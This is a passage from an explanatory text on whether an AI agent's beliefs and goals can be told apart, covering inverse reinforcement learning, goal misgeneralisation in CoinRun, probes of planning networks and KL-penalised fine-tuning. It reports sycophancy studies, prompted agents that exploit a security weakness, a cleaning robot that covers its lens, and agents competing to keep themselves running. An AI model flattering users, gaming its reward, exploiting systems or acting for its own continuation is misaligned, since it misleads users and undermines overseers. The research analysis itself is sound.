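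These figures come from OpenAI, and outsiders can't inspect the reward signal. But the company had little reason to invent an embarrassing fault, and users had noticed the goblins too. The habit did not lower test scores, and a single goblin in an answer seemed harmless. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the first connection to the cause only after releasing GPT-5.4, when the references had become even more frequent.

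## Can the separation show whether a goal or a belief is wrong?

If an agent keeps its world model and preference distribution separate, an engineer who sees it do something unwanted can inspect each part, correct one and check whether the behaviour changes. This usually shows which part was wrong. Identifying the faulty part is much harder when the engineer can see only the agent's behaviour, because a mistaken belief and a mistaken goal can produce the same choices.

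### When engineers can read both parts

Suppose the delivery robot reaches a landing with a red door and a blue door. The recipient's office is behind the blue door, and a storeroom is behind the red one. The designers want the parcel in the office, but the robot may have a mistaken world model, a mistaken preference or both.

| World model | Preference | Door the robot opens | How to recognise the case |
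|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Office | Blue | The model matches the building and the preference matches the work order |
| Mistaken about the doors | Office | Red | The preference reads "office"; correcting the model sends the robot to the blue door |
| Accurate | Storeroom | Red | The preference reads "storeroom"; replacing it sends the robot to the blue door |
| Mistaken about the doors | Storeroom | Blue | The robot delivers correctly until somebody corrects only one of the two parts |

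The robot with two mistakes passes any test that only counts deliveries, because the mistakes cancel out. An engineer who corrects its false belief will see deliveries start to fail, and may wrongly conclude that the original belief was true.

The safest way to run these tests is to replay the decision offline. The engineer takes the arrays and location estimate the robot had when it chose a door, replaces one part and recalculates the scores. The arrays must date from that moment because the robot may have learned about the doors since. Comparing scores is better than comparing single actions because a robot with low precision sometimes opens the other door by chance.

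Engineers can test the world model against the building, but they can't tell from the building whether the goal "storeroom" is a mistake. For that they need the work order or the person who wrote it. The same is true of the cleaning robot that covers its lens.

Some faults don't fit in the table because they come from how the agent scores plans or searches for them. The delivery robot scored guaranteed success worse than a 95% chance of it, and a planner that compared fixed sequences of actions never entered the hall with the best route. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Active Inference* that unexpected behaviour in an active inference agent comes from a wrong belief, an unusual preference or an incorrect model assumption, because the agent's decision mechanism always minimises expected free energy. The mechanism does do this, but minimising expected free energy may not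 be what the designers needed. If a replay with an accurate model and the intended preference still produces the bad choice, the engineer should look at the scoring or the search.

The connection between the two parts can also fail, as it did when the cleaning robot's retrained model listed its states in a different order. An engineer reading C will notice this only if they also check which state each number belongs to. A trained neural network may have no array like C to inspect.

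### The same choice from opposite causes

An observer who sees only that the robot opened the red door has at least two explanations. The robot may want the office, with a preference of 0.9, and mistakenly give a probability of 0.9 to the office being behind the red door. Or it may want the storeroom, with a preference of 0.9, and correctly give a probability of 0.9 to the storeroom being there. If the robot always sees which room it has entered, ambiguity is zero and risk decides:

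| | Risk of the red door | Risk of the blue door |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the office, mistaken about the doors | 0 | 1.76 |
| Wants the storeroom, right about the doors | 0 | 1.76 |

Reversing both the belief and the preference leaves every score unchanged. At a precision of one, either robot opens the red door about 85% of the time, so an observer could watch thousands of decisions and still not know which robot it was, as long as the robot learned nothing between them.

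Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour usually avoid this problem by making an assumption about beliefs. *Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover an agent's reward function from its actions, and economists use a very similar method called *dynamic discrete choice*. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that both fields assume people choose actions that maximise expected reward, given their beliefs about the consequences.

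Recovering preferences is appealing because they may still apply when circumstances change. For example, Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the rate has varied too little for past data to show what a lower tax would do. Economists estimated what Danish drivers want from a car and used this to calculate how they would behave under other taxes. The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route. It improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

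If a driver takes a slow road because she wrongly thinks the motorway is closed, a method that assumes she knows the roads will infer that she prefers slow ones. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel research, warns that a learned reward can reflect people's beliefs as well as their preferences when the analyst's model leaves out something that matters.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

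Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is often not the right one. They use the term *planner* for whatever turns a reward function into behaviour, including any biases or false beliefs. In their setup, an observer has perfect knowledge of the person's policy (a rule for what to do in every situation) and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

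Without further assumptions, any reward function will do, since somebody can always define a planner that produces the observed policy regardless of the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann then measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a planner and a reward function. They find that some very short explanations are useless:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner is a copy of the observed policy.
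- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets −1 for doing whatever they in fact do, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

These explanations are short because any program that outputs a planner and a reward function needs only a few more lines to compute the policy, and a few more to turn that policy into one of the three. So none of them can be much longer than the shortest possible explanation. A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it would have to include details such as how much an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate, and why it seems to sway them less for wine.

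They also prove that we can't use simplicity to tell a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the reward function and make the planner do the opposite of what it did before, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. This is the general form of the two-door example, where, for any given goal, the robot that is right about the doors and the robot that is mistaken act in opposite ways.

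An assistant that tries to serve people by watching them could fail badly. If it assumes nothing about how they turn goals into actions, then whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible shortfall.

The argument's weak point is its claim that sensible explanations are much longer, which is a conjecture with informal support. The proofs about simplicity hold only for programming languages in which the conversions between explanations are short, but that restriction seems reasonable. Even if the conjecture is wrong, the reversed explanation remains. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that they can't derive these from observation alone. People often agree about when somebody else is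 being irrational, so they presumably share some of these assumptions.

Engineers studying an agent they built have an advantage because they may know its planner. If they wrote the scoring formula, they can rule out the possibility that the agent has no goals and only copies a list of actions. But knowing the formula isn't enough to tell the two robots at the red door apart, since both use the same formula.

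### Rewards that contain forecasts

Even an observer who knows the planner and the agent's beliefs may be unable to recover the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard result that behaviour in one environment determines a reward for states and actions only up to *shaping*, however much data the observer collects. Shaping moves reward between the steps of a route without changing which route is best.

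Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 for a delivery and nothing for anything else, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. From the lobby, it can take the ramp or call the lift, which comes with probability 0.875 on each call. An observer could fit its behaviour just as well with a different reward function: 3.5 for each call, 6 for a delivery once the lift has come, −4 for sending the lift away unused, and 10 for a delivery by ramp. The lift takes 1/0.875, or about 1.14, calls on average, so the calls earn an average of 4. Adding the 6 for the delivery makes the lift route worth 10, the same as under the original reward function.

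When the lift breaks down, a robot with the true reward takes the ramp. A robot with the reward the observer learned stays in the lobby pressing the button, because it can earn 3.5 each time it calls the lift, even though the lift never comes. The 3.5 is the old probability that the lift will come (0.875) multiplied by the value the observer assigned to its arrival (4). The learned reward therefore includes a forecast as well as the preference the observer meant to learn.

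Watching the robot in other circumstances can expose the mistake. If the robot takes the ramp when it knows the lift is broken, it evidently doesn't earn 3.5 for each call. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Cao and colleagues with showing in 2021 that data from several environments can reduce this ambiguity. Assuming that rewards depend only on the state can also help, but the lecture note shows that this works only if the environment's transitions meet a further condition.

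Some questions can be answered without knowing the true reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that we can estimate a quantity if it is the same under every reward function that fits the behaviour. This lets us estimate the difference in value between the lift and the ramp in the present building, but not what the robot would do without a working lift.

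Observing behaviour in several environments doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an unknown planner could make mistakes in all of them. In practice, researchers assume a simple model of how people act on their preferences, such as that they always take the best action or that they take better actions more often. Skalse and Abate expect every such model to be wrong to some extent, so they work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the standard models before the inferred reward becomes unreliable.

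In earlier experiments, a poor model of human behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. Errors about which options people had can be catastrophic. For example, if a building's ramp has been locked all year, an observer who thinks it was open may conclude that everyone in the building dislikes ramps.

### Changing the evidence

An engineer who can intervene doesn't have to rely on whatever the agent happens to do. At the two doors, the obvious intervention is to put an accurate sign on the blue door that reads "office". Suppose each robot's model makes that sign 99 times as likely if the office is there as if it isn't. Updating by Bayes' rule gives:

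| | Probability that the office is behind the blue door, before and after | Risk of the red door after | Risk of the blue door after | Door with the lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the office, mistaken about the doors | 0.1, then 0.917 | 1.83 | 0.002 | Blue |
| Wants the storeroom, right about the doors | 0.9, then 0.999 | 0.10 | 2.29 | Red |

Of the robots with one mistake, only the one with the false belief changes its choice. The sign also reveals the errors of the robot with two mistakes, which had been opening the blue door for the wrong reason and now opens the red one.

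The test assumes that evidence moves the robot's beliefs in the right direction, so it doesn't refute Armstrong and Mindermann. A robot that wanted the storeroom but read signs backwards would also switch to the blue door. A robot that wanted the office but ignored signs would keep opening the red door, like the one that wants the storeroom. But the assumption is much weaker than full rationality, and engineers can check it separately. They might ask the robot to report what is behind a labelled door when no delivery depends on the answer, or read the relevant entries in table A.

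### Can a wrong world model produce flattery?

Language models sometimes agree with users who are plainly wrong, a fault known as *sycophancy*. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can follow rationally from a mistaken model of what users approve of, even though it looks like a preference for pleasing people. The paper adapts a theory from economics about agents that choose well according to a model that can't represent the truth. Such an agent may keep taking a bad action because the resulting data support the belief that justifies it.

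In their model, an agent wants approval and can either agree with a false claim or correct it. It believes that agreeing earns approval with probability θ and correcting earns it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent users who like both responses or dislike both. If it agrees in a share *a* of cases, it eventually learns:

θ = *a* × (true approval for agreeing) + (1 − *a*) × (1 − true approval for correcting)

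Suppose users approve of 60% of agreements and 90% of corrections. An agent that always agrees learns that θ is 0.6, concludes that corrections would earn approval only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and keeps correcting. The tipping point is agreeing 80% of the time. An agent that learned the two probabilities separately, and tried both responses often enough, would settle on correcting.

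Honesty may not last even when users reward it more than agreement. If users approve of 40% of corrections and only 20% of agreements, always agreeing lowers θ to 0.2, so the agent switches to correcting. That raises θ to 0.6, so it switches back. Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only lasting behaviour for this agent if users approve of more than half of corrections and fewer than half of agreements.

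This is a clear example of a mistaken model making an agent look as if it has a different goal. But if users really do approve of agreement more often, an agent that seeks approval will flatter them even with an accurate model. In that case, the designers' mistake was to make approval the goal.

To test the theory, Xu and colleagues gave language models questions that contained a false belief, such as that the earth is flat, and had them choose between two actions, AGREE and CORRECT. The models included Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, and came from what Xu and colleagues count as six families. The experiment covered a 10 × 10 grid of approval rates, with ten runs of 50 steps for each combination. Because their weights didn't change, the models could learn only from the last ten exchanges, which the prompt listed.

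The results broadly matched the theory. The models almost always corrected users when only corrections earned high rewards, and almost always agreed when only agreement did. When both earned high rewards, the outcome varied between runs. The models switched answers most often when both earned low rewards.

But simpler explanations would produce much of the same pattern. Suppose a model repeats any answer that was just rewarded and changes any answer that wasn't. It would switch on 80% of steps if both answers succeeded 20% of the time, and on 20% of steps if both succeeded 80% of the time. If agreement succeeded 20% of the time and correction 90%, it would agree on only about 11% of steps. This rule contains no model of users, so the pattern is weak evidence that the language models had the particular false model in the theory. A model that rarely tried one answer could also get stuck on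 the other simply because its last ten exchanges contained no evidence about the answer it rarely tried.

The prompt also told the models to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history to see what was rewarded. A model that agreed when agreement was rewarded was therefore following its instructions. The experiment shows how these models respond when told to pursue a reward, which may not explain why they flatter users who give no such instruction.

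### Deception, or a prompt that changes two things

The second half of *Epistemic Traps* concerns an agent that can REPORT a security weakness for a guaranteed reward of 10 or EXPLOIT it for a reward of 100 if nobody catches the agent and −100 if somebody does. Exploiting has the higher expected reward if the chance of getting caught is below 45%.

The theory restricts the agent's beliefs to a fixed range. If an agent can't believe the risk is above 10%, it will settle on 10% even if it loses 100 every time, and it will expect exploiting to earn 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. An agent that can't believe the risk is below 90% expects to lose 80 and always reports. With a range from 10% to 60%, the agent may settle on either action when exploiting really is better. When the true risk exceeds 45%, the agent would learn to stop if it exploited repeatedly, but it learns nothing about the risk while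 it reports, so it can keep an optimistic belief.

Xu and colleagues used prompts to create all three kinds of agent and ran each at 11 true levels of risk, again with 50 steps and ten runs per condition. The overconfident agents exploited almost every time, even when getting caught was certain. The pessimistic agents almost never exploited, even when there was no risk. The agents with the middle range fell in between and exploited less as the risk rose, but often didn't stop completely above 45%. Xu and colleagues conclude that an agent's fixed beliefs determine its safety and that the true risk matters much less.

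The prompts make this hard to accept. The overconfident agent's prompt describes it as a "Red Team hacker" that estimates the risk at less than 10% and rarely updates this, even after failures. The pessimistic agent's prompt describes it as a "cautious Security Researcher" and includes the line "Safety is your highest priority". These prompts change the agent's role and priorities together with its beliefs, so, as in the two-door problem, the experiment can't show which change affected its behaviour. A cleaner design would combine each role with each estimate of risk. Including a hacker who expects to get caught and a cautious researcher who doesn't would show whether the role or the risk estimate matters.

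The prompts also describe the behaviour that the theory predicts. A model that keeps exploiting after being told to ignore its failures is following its instructions. The agent with the middle range was told how to calculate its estimate: take the frequency of failures so far and limit it to between 0.10 and 0.60. Agreement between the six families therefore shows mainly that they all follow instructions.

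A more basic problem with blaming the world model is that an agent with perfectly accurate beliefs would also exploit at any risk below 45%, because the game's designers made a successful exploit worth ten times as much as an honest report. If they never want an exploit, the preference is wrong. Setting the reward for an undetected exploit below 10 would make reporting the better choice at every level of risk, without requiring the agent to believe anything false.

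Xu and colleagues instead recommend shaping what the agent can believe, which they call *Subjective Model Engineering*. They suggest, for example, preventing the part of a system that assesses risk from reporting a low probability of failure. This might well make the agent cautious, but it builds a preference into the forecast, as in the robot arm that misjudged its own position. An operator who used the same forecast to decide whether the security system worked would get a misleading answer.

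### Fitting a model to an AI system's behaviour

Psychiatrists have a related problem, because patients can have similar symptoms for different reasons. In *computational phenotyping*, researchers fit a model to a patient's choices, and the best-fitting parameters can indicate traits such as unusually strong preferences or a tendency to expect the worst. Wilson and colleagues propose doing the same with AI systems, whether or not their designers used active inference. If the method worked, it could estimate a system's beliefs and preferences without anyone examining its internals.

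Their worked example is a version of the T-maze, where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. Here the reward is cheese, the other arm gives a shock, and the agent has to stay in whichever arm it enters. They measure agency by *empowerment*, which expresses how many distinguishable futures an agent can choose between:

| Where the agent is | Distinguishable options | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, since left and right both offer the same gamble | 1 bit |
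| Trapped on the left or right | 1 | 0 bits |
| At the cue | 3 | 1.585 bits |

Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs by hand and calculated what followed. They didn't fit a model to the behaviour of any AI system, so the example doesn't test whether phenotyping can recover beliefs or preferences.

Empowerment also doesn't help distinguish a preference from a mistake. Wilson and colleagues note that an agent might lose empowerment by going straight to one side either because it prefers to see the same thing repeatedly or because it has inferred or learned something wrongly. Its empowerment in bits is the same in both cases. They also discuss a version of the measure that takes preferences into account, but it gives an agent that likes cheese a score of 0 everywhere because the agent always makes the same choice.

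The paper then matches levels of empowerment to kinds of regulation, with physical constraints for systems at 0 bits and influence on preferences for systems near the maximum. That is a lot to conclude from one maze, especially since the score depends on how the designers describe the maze. In the version that comes with *pymdp*, for example, observations also include the agent's position, and empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent visits the cue.

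Fitting an active inference model means assuming a fixed planner, in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. This narrows the possible explanations, but if the system works in some other way, the fitted beliefs and preferences could both be wrong and still predict its choices. A sensible first test would be to fit the model to artificial agents with known arrays, including pairs like the two robots at the red door, and check whether it recovers those arrays. The experimenters would also have to change what the agents know, because passive records of their choices can't separate such pairs.

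### Does a goal mean anything without its model?

Some people doubt that goals are the right thing to examine. In their view, an agent's goal is just a future state in its current plan, and the agent may drop that state as soon as its predictions change. The meaning of an instruction to make people happy depends on what happiness is, how to recognise it and which ways of producing it are acceptable. They conclude that people and AI systems should try to agree on how to reason, on science and ethics, and on the facts. Their plans will then agree too, whereas without that agreement they will plan differently from the same instruction.

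The objection is right that a preference has no meaning apart from the states it refers to, as the cleaning robot's reordered states showed.

But agents that agree about the world can still disagree about what to do. Two delivery robots with identical models of the landing will open different doors if one's work order lists the office and the other's lists the storeroom. Even two copies of the same agent can conflict. If each aims to keep itself running and there is enough power for only one, they can compete without either being wrong about anything.

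Requiring people and AI systems to agree on ethics as well would remove some of these conflicts, but it would do so by reintroducing preferences under another name. Armstrong and Mindermann connect their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. To check a preference, engineers therefore have to use the world model to find out which real situations it ranks highly, and then ask the people the agent works for whether they want those situations.

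## Do trained neural networks keep predictions and preferences apart?

Engineers can check a preference only if they can find it. The delivery robot stores its preferences in a separate array, but most deployed systems are neural networks with no such array. Training adjusts a network's weights together until the network behaves well. It doesn't label which weights predict what will happen and which favour one outcome over another, so researchers have to work that out afterwards.

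### Running past the coin

In *goal misgeneralisation*, developers reward the right thing, but the trained system competently pursues something else in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) using CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns points only for reaching a coin. They trained agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels with the coin always at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

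On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward, so the reward did not favor either goal. Putting the coin in a random place on just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. A second paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment and found that agents learned to collect coins anywhere if the training coins were spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

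Like Dreamer, these agents have an actor and a critic. If the critic had learned that coins are valuable, its estimate of future reward should have been higher when a coin was in view. Across 950 images, the coin made no discernible difference to the estimate, which was much higher at the end of the level.

The researchers then made the end wall passable. The actor went through it and kept going right all 114 times it got that far, even though the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall. An actor that followed the critic would have stopped there. The actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin from the same reward, so an engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would have been wrong.

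Another of their games shows how a forecast can become part of a learned goal. The agent earns reward only for opening chests, and each chest uses up one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Valuing every key makes sense only if chests will be plentiful, and the agent kept doing so when they were scarce.

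Langosco and colleagues distinguish a wrong goal from simple incompetence by testing whether an agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of some reward or by a fixed rule for reacting to what it saw. Goal misgeneralisation means that the reward explanation fits better but the agent earns little of the intended reward. In a simple grid world, a path to the goal's old location was about eight million times more probable under the reward explanation. They warn that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

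### Which goals do agents learn?

Adding a few unusual levels may not be enough if training rewards only the average score. Suppose 1% of CoinRun levels have the coin somewhere else, and an agent that always runs right misses it there. The agent still averages 9.9 points out of 10, so training that gets within 1% of the best possible average may never correct it. But on those levels its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible score, is the full 10 points.

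*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on random levels, though they didn't always find the policy described by the theory. The guarantee depends on designers including levels where the intended and unintended goals differ. For example, if the coin an agent should collect is always on the right, an agent that learns to run right has no regret.

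Commercial systems usually go through several stages of training. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens to goals learned in earlier stages, using 108 agents in small mazes. Twelve learned to reach one object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. The other 96 learned one such goal and then a second. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with two objects and counted which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

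The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, fitted the scores to some of the pairs, and used them to predict which object the agent chose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were right 89.7% of the time, even though the agents' rewards had never required them to rank these objects.

An agent's preferences also depended on its whole training history. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals did share a feature, its value grew and the agent learned less about the second goal's new features. Training on the same two goals in the opposite order could therefore produce quite different preferences. Retraining a network may not remove the old goal, whereas overwriting a C array removes the old preference completely.

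Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a simple model that tracks how much an agent values each feature. It's less clear how far these patterns carry over to other networks. Shape usually mattered more than colour for Brown and Young's agents, but an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

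### Recovering a world model from a policy

None of these agents had an explicit world model. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals must still have learned a world model. They also show how to recover the model from the agent's policy, here the rule that chooses an action based on the history so far and the given goal.

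A goal in the theorem is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The agent must succeed at every goal up to depth *n* with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability, so δ limits how far it can fall short. The environment must have a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. Its transition probabilities must stay fixed, and the agent must see the state directly. The proof also assumes the agent always makes the same choice in the same circumstances.

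The method recovers a transition probability by offering the agent a series of either-or goals. For example, an experimenter could ask the delivery robot to call the lift 100 times and let it succeed if the lift comes at most *r* times or if it comes more than *r* times. The robot must choose between these goals with its first action. If *r* is 50, a competent robot chooses "more than 50", because the lift comes on 87.5% of calls. If *r* is 95, it chooses "at most 95". Its choice switches when *r* is about 87 or 88, so the experimenter can infer the probability without examining the network's internals.

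If P is the true transition probability, the error in the recovered value is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.875 and δ = 0.1, the error limit is about 0.16 for goals of depth 11, 0.05 for depth 101 and 0.016 for depth 1,001. Agents that can handle deeper goals must therefore have learned more accurate models. The limit is less informative for rare events, because a small absolute error can still be many times the true probability.

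The theorem doesn't cover agents that care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can have a policy that reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

They tested a simplified version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error was low and fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the proof to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that can't see the whole state. It also describes cases where recovery can fail. For instance, if every state looks the same to the agent, the best policy may not depend on the transition probabilities.

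The experimenter has to supply the goals, so the theorem does not recover them. Planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world model. Richens and colleagues derive a world model from a policy and a goal. Their method could work on the two robots at the red door only if somebody already knew which room each robot was trying to reach. It doesn't apply to the CoinRun agents, because they have no input for setting a different goal.

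An agent that meets the conditions keeps predictions and preferences apart in one sense, because people can change its goal without retraining it and it will still use the same information about its surroundings. But the proof shows only that the policy contains this information, not where the network stores it or whether the network uses it to plan.

### Plans inside a network

Researchers have to look at a network's internal activity to find out whether it plans. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this with a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned from rewards alone, without a separate model of how boxes move, and runs three rounds of computation before each move.

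The researchers first trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For every square on the board, one probe predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction. Another predicted whether a box would leave the square and in which direction. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board, so the network had apparently worked out much of its route in advance. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, the predicted routes became more accurate with the extra computation.

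A probe can find information that the network never uses, so they also changed the network's activity. They built levels with a short and a long route, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for the right direction at the start of the long one. As a control, they repeated this with patterns from untrained probes.

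| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained patterns worked much more often than the controls, which is good evidence that the network acts on these plans. However, the control results varied a lot between probes in five of the six comparisons, all but the box at layer 3, so the size of the advantage in those five is uncertain.

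A plan combines prediction and preference. "This box will move right" is a forecast of the network's own behaviour, which depends on both how boxes move and the network's preference for where they end up. Bush and colleagues looked for plans but did not look for a separate representation of the goal.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) come closer to dividing a Sokoban network into parts. They found that the network stores future moves in particular activation channels, each representing one direction. The weights connecting these channels encode how each move changes a position, so they form part of a transition model. The network uses these weights to extend routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.

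In this network, some of the knowledge about movement is stored in identifiable weights, while the positions of the targets are part of each new board. A person can change where the boxes go by changing the targets. But training has also built the aim of putting boxes on targets into the weights, and adding a preference that the board can't show, such as using as few pushes as possible, would probably require more training.

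Language models are much harder to separate into components, but researchers have found some of the same components in them. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies a language model that moves through a grid towards a goal. Probes recovered a rough map from the model's activations, including approximate positions for the agent and the goal, and its moves were broadly consistent with that map. When the model reasoned before acting, its activations encoded less about the map and more about the next move. The probe results show that the model tracks the goal's location, which is easier to find than what makes the model move towards it.

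### A predictor multiplied by a preference

A base language model learns to predict text. Developers then often train it on a reward that estimates which answers people prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that rewards alone would make the model put all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward were perfect. Developers usually prevent this with a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that training maximises:

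average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty, so a larger β weakens the effect of the reward. In the earlier formula for turning rewards into a C array, β multiplied the reward, so a larger β strengthened its effect.

Korbak and colleagues show that the best solution is a product of the two parts:

trained probability = base probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

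Z is the total that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this is the best solution, call the right-hand side the target and substitute it into the objective, which becomes:

β ln Z − β × KL(trained model ‖ target)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The second is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when the trained model equals the target.

Suppose a user asks whether a business plan will work. The base model answers "no" with probability 0.7 and "yes" with probability 0.3, and the reward is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". With β = 0.5, the two products are:

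no: 0.7 × e⁰ = 0.7

yes: 0.3 × e² ≈ 2.217

Dividing by their total of 2.917 gives 0.24 for "no" and 0.76 for "yes". With a β of 5, the probability of "yes" would rise only to 0.34.

The trained model's probabilities don't reveal how much came from prediction and how much from preference. A base model of 0.5/0.5 with a reward difference of 0.576 would produce the same 0.24 and 0.76, and so would a base model of 0.24/0.76 with no reward at all. But an engineer who has kept the base model, and knows β, can recover the reward from the log ratio of the two models:

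no: 0.5 × ln(0.24 / 0.7) ≈ −0.535

yes: 0.5 × ln(0.76 / 0.3) ≈ 0.465

The difference is 1, as it should be. Both values are 0.535 too low because the unknown Z shifts them equally. Z is different for every question, so the method can compare two answers to one question but not answers to different questions.

Developers can also keep predictions and preferences separate. Korbak and colleagues mention filtering, where a program samples answers from the base model and discards the unacceptable ones. If the rule bans swearing, the relative probabilities of all the other answers stay the same. An operator can also change the rule without retraining the model, although filtering wastes a lot of computation if most answers fail.

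### What happens to the model's forecasts?

If the base model's 0.3 was a good estimate of the plan's chance of success, the trained model's 0.76 is a bad one, as expected when the reward is higher for good news. But under the formula, even a reward for correct answers makes the model overconfident. Suppose "no" is correct 70% of the time in cases like this, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is then 0.7 for "no" and 0.3 for "yes", and with β = 0.5 the trained model says "no" with probability 0.84. It chooses the better answer more often, but that answer is still correct only 70% of the time.

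This doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost the accurate estimate. If raters rewarded accurate percentages, it might still write "about 30%" when a user asks for the plan's chance of success. The probability that a model will *say* something differs from the probability it states, and training can change one without the other. So a change in the first is weak evidence that the model's factual beliefs have changed. A better test would be to ask the base model and the trained model for estimates about the same events, then compare both with what happened.

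Real training also departs from the formula. The network may be unable to represent the target exactly, and developers usually stop training before it gets as close as it can. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the base model. The paper says the mathematical result probably does not apply to early stopping, though the two methods may behave similarly in practice. It also cites evidence that the penalty raises the measured reward at the same distance without improving what developers actually want.

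The measured reward is an estimate. Korbak and colleagues cite two projects in which human raters agreed with each other only 68% and 72% of the time. They also acknowledge that their theory doesn't explain why average reward tends to rise with the square root of the divergence during training.

These problems limit what the log ratio can reveal. In a real system, it measures everything that training changed, including errors in the reward model and side effects of other training stages. It also provides little information about situations that training didn't cover. The CoinRun agents were trained with a correct reward, but recovering that reward would not have been enough to predict that they would run past the coin.

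### Do language models have stable preferences?

Researchers can also ask a language model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which included "You receive a pet parrot", and asked which they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options reversed to reduce the effect of their order.

They then fitted each outcome with an average utility μ and a variance σ², to allow for inconsistent answers:

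probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x's average utility is 1 higher than y's and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x over y about 84% of the time. The fit was better for larger models. The largest models showed circular preferences, preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, in fewer than 1% of sampled triples.

Some tests examined how the models combined preferences with predictions. For a model that maximises expected utility, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should match the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their probabilities. Larger models came closer to matching this average, even when the question didn't give the probabilities. They behaved more as if they had both a forecast and a set of values, but a model could have learned a suitable value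 for the whole event directly from text.

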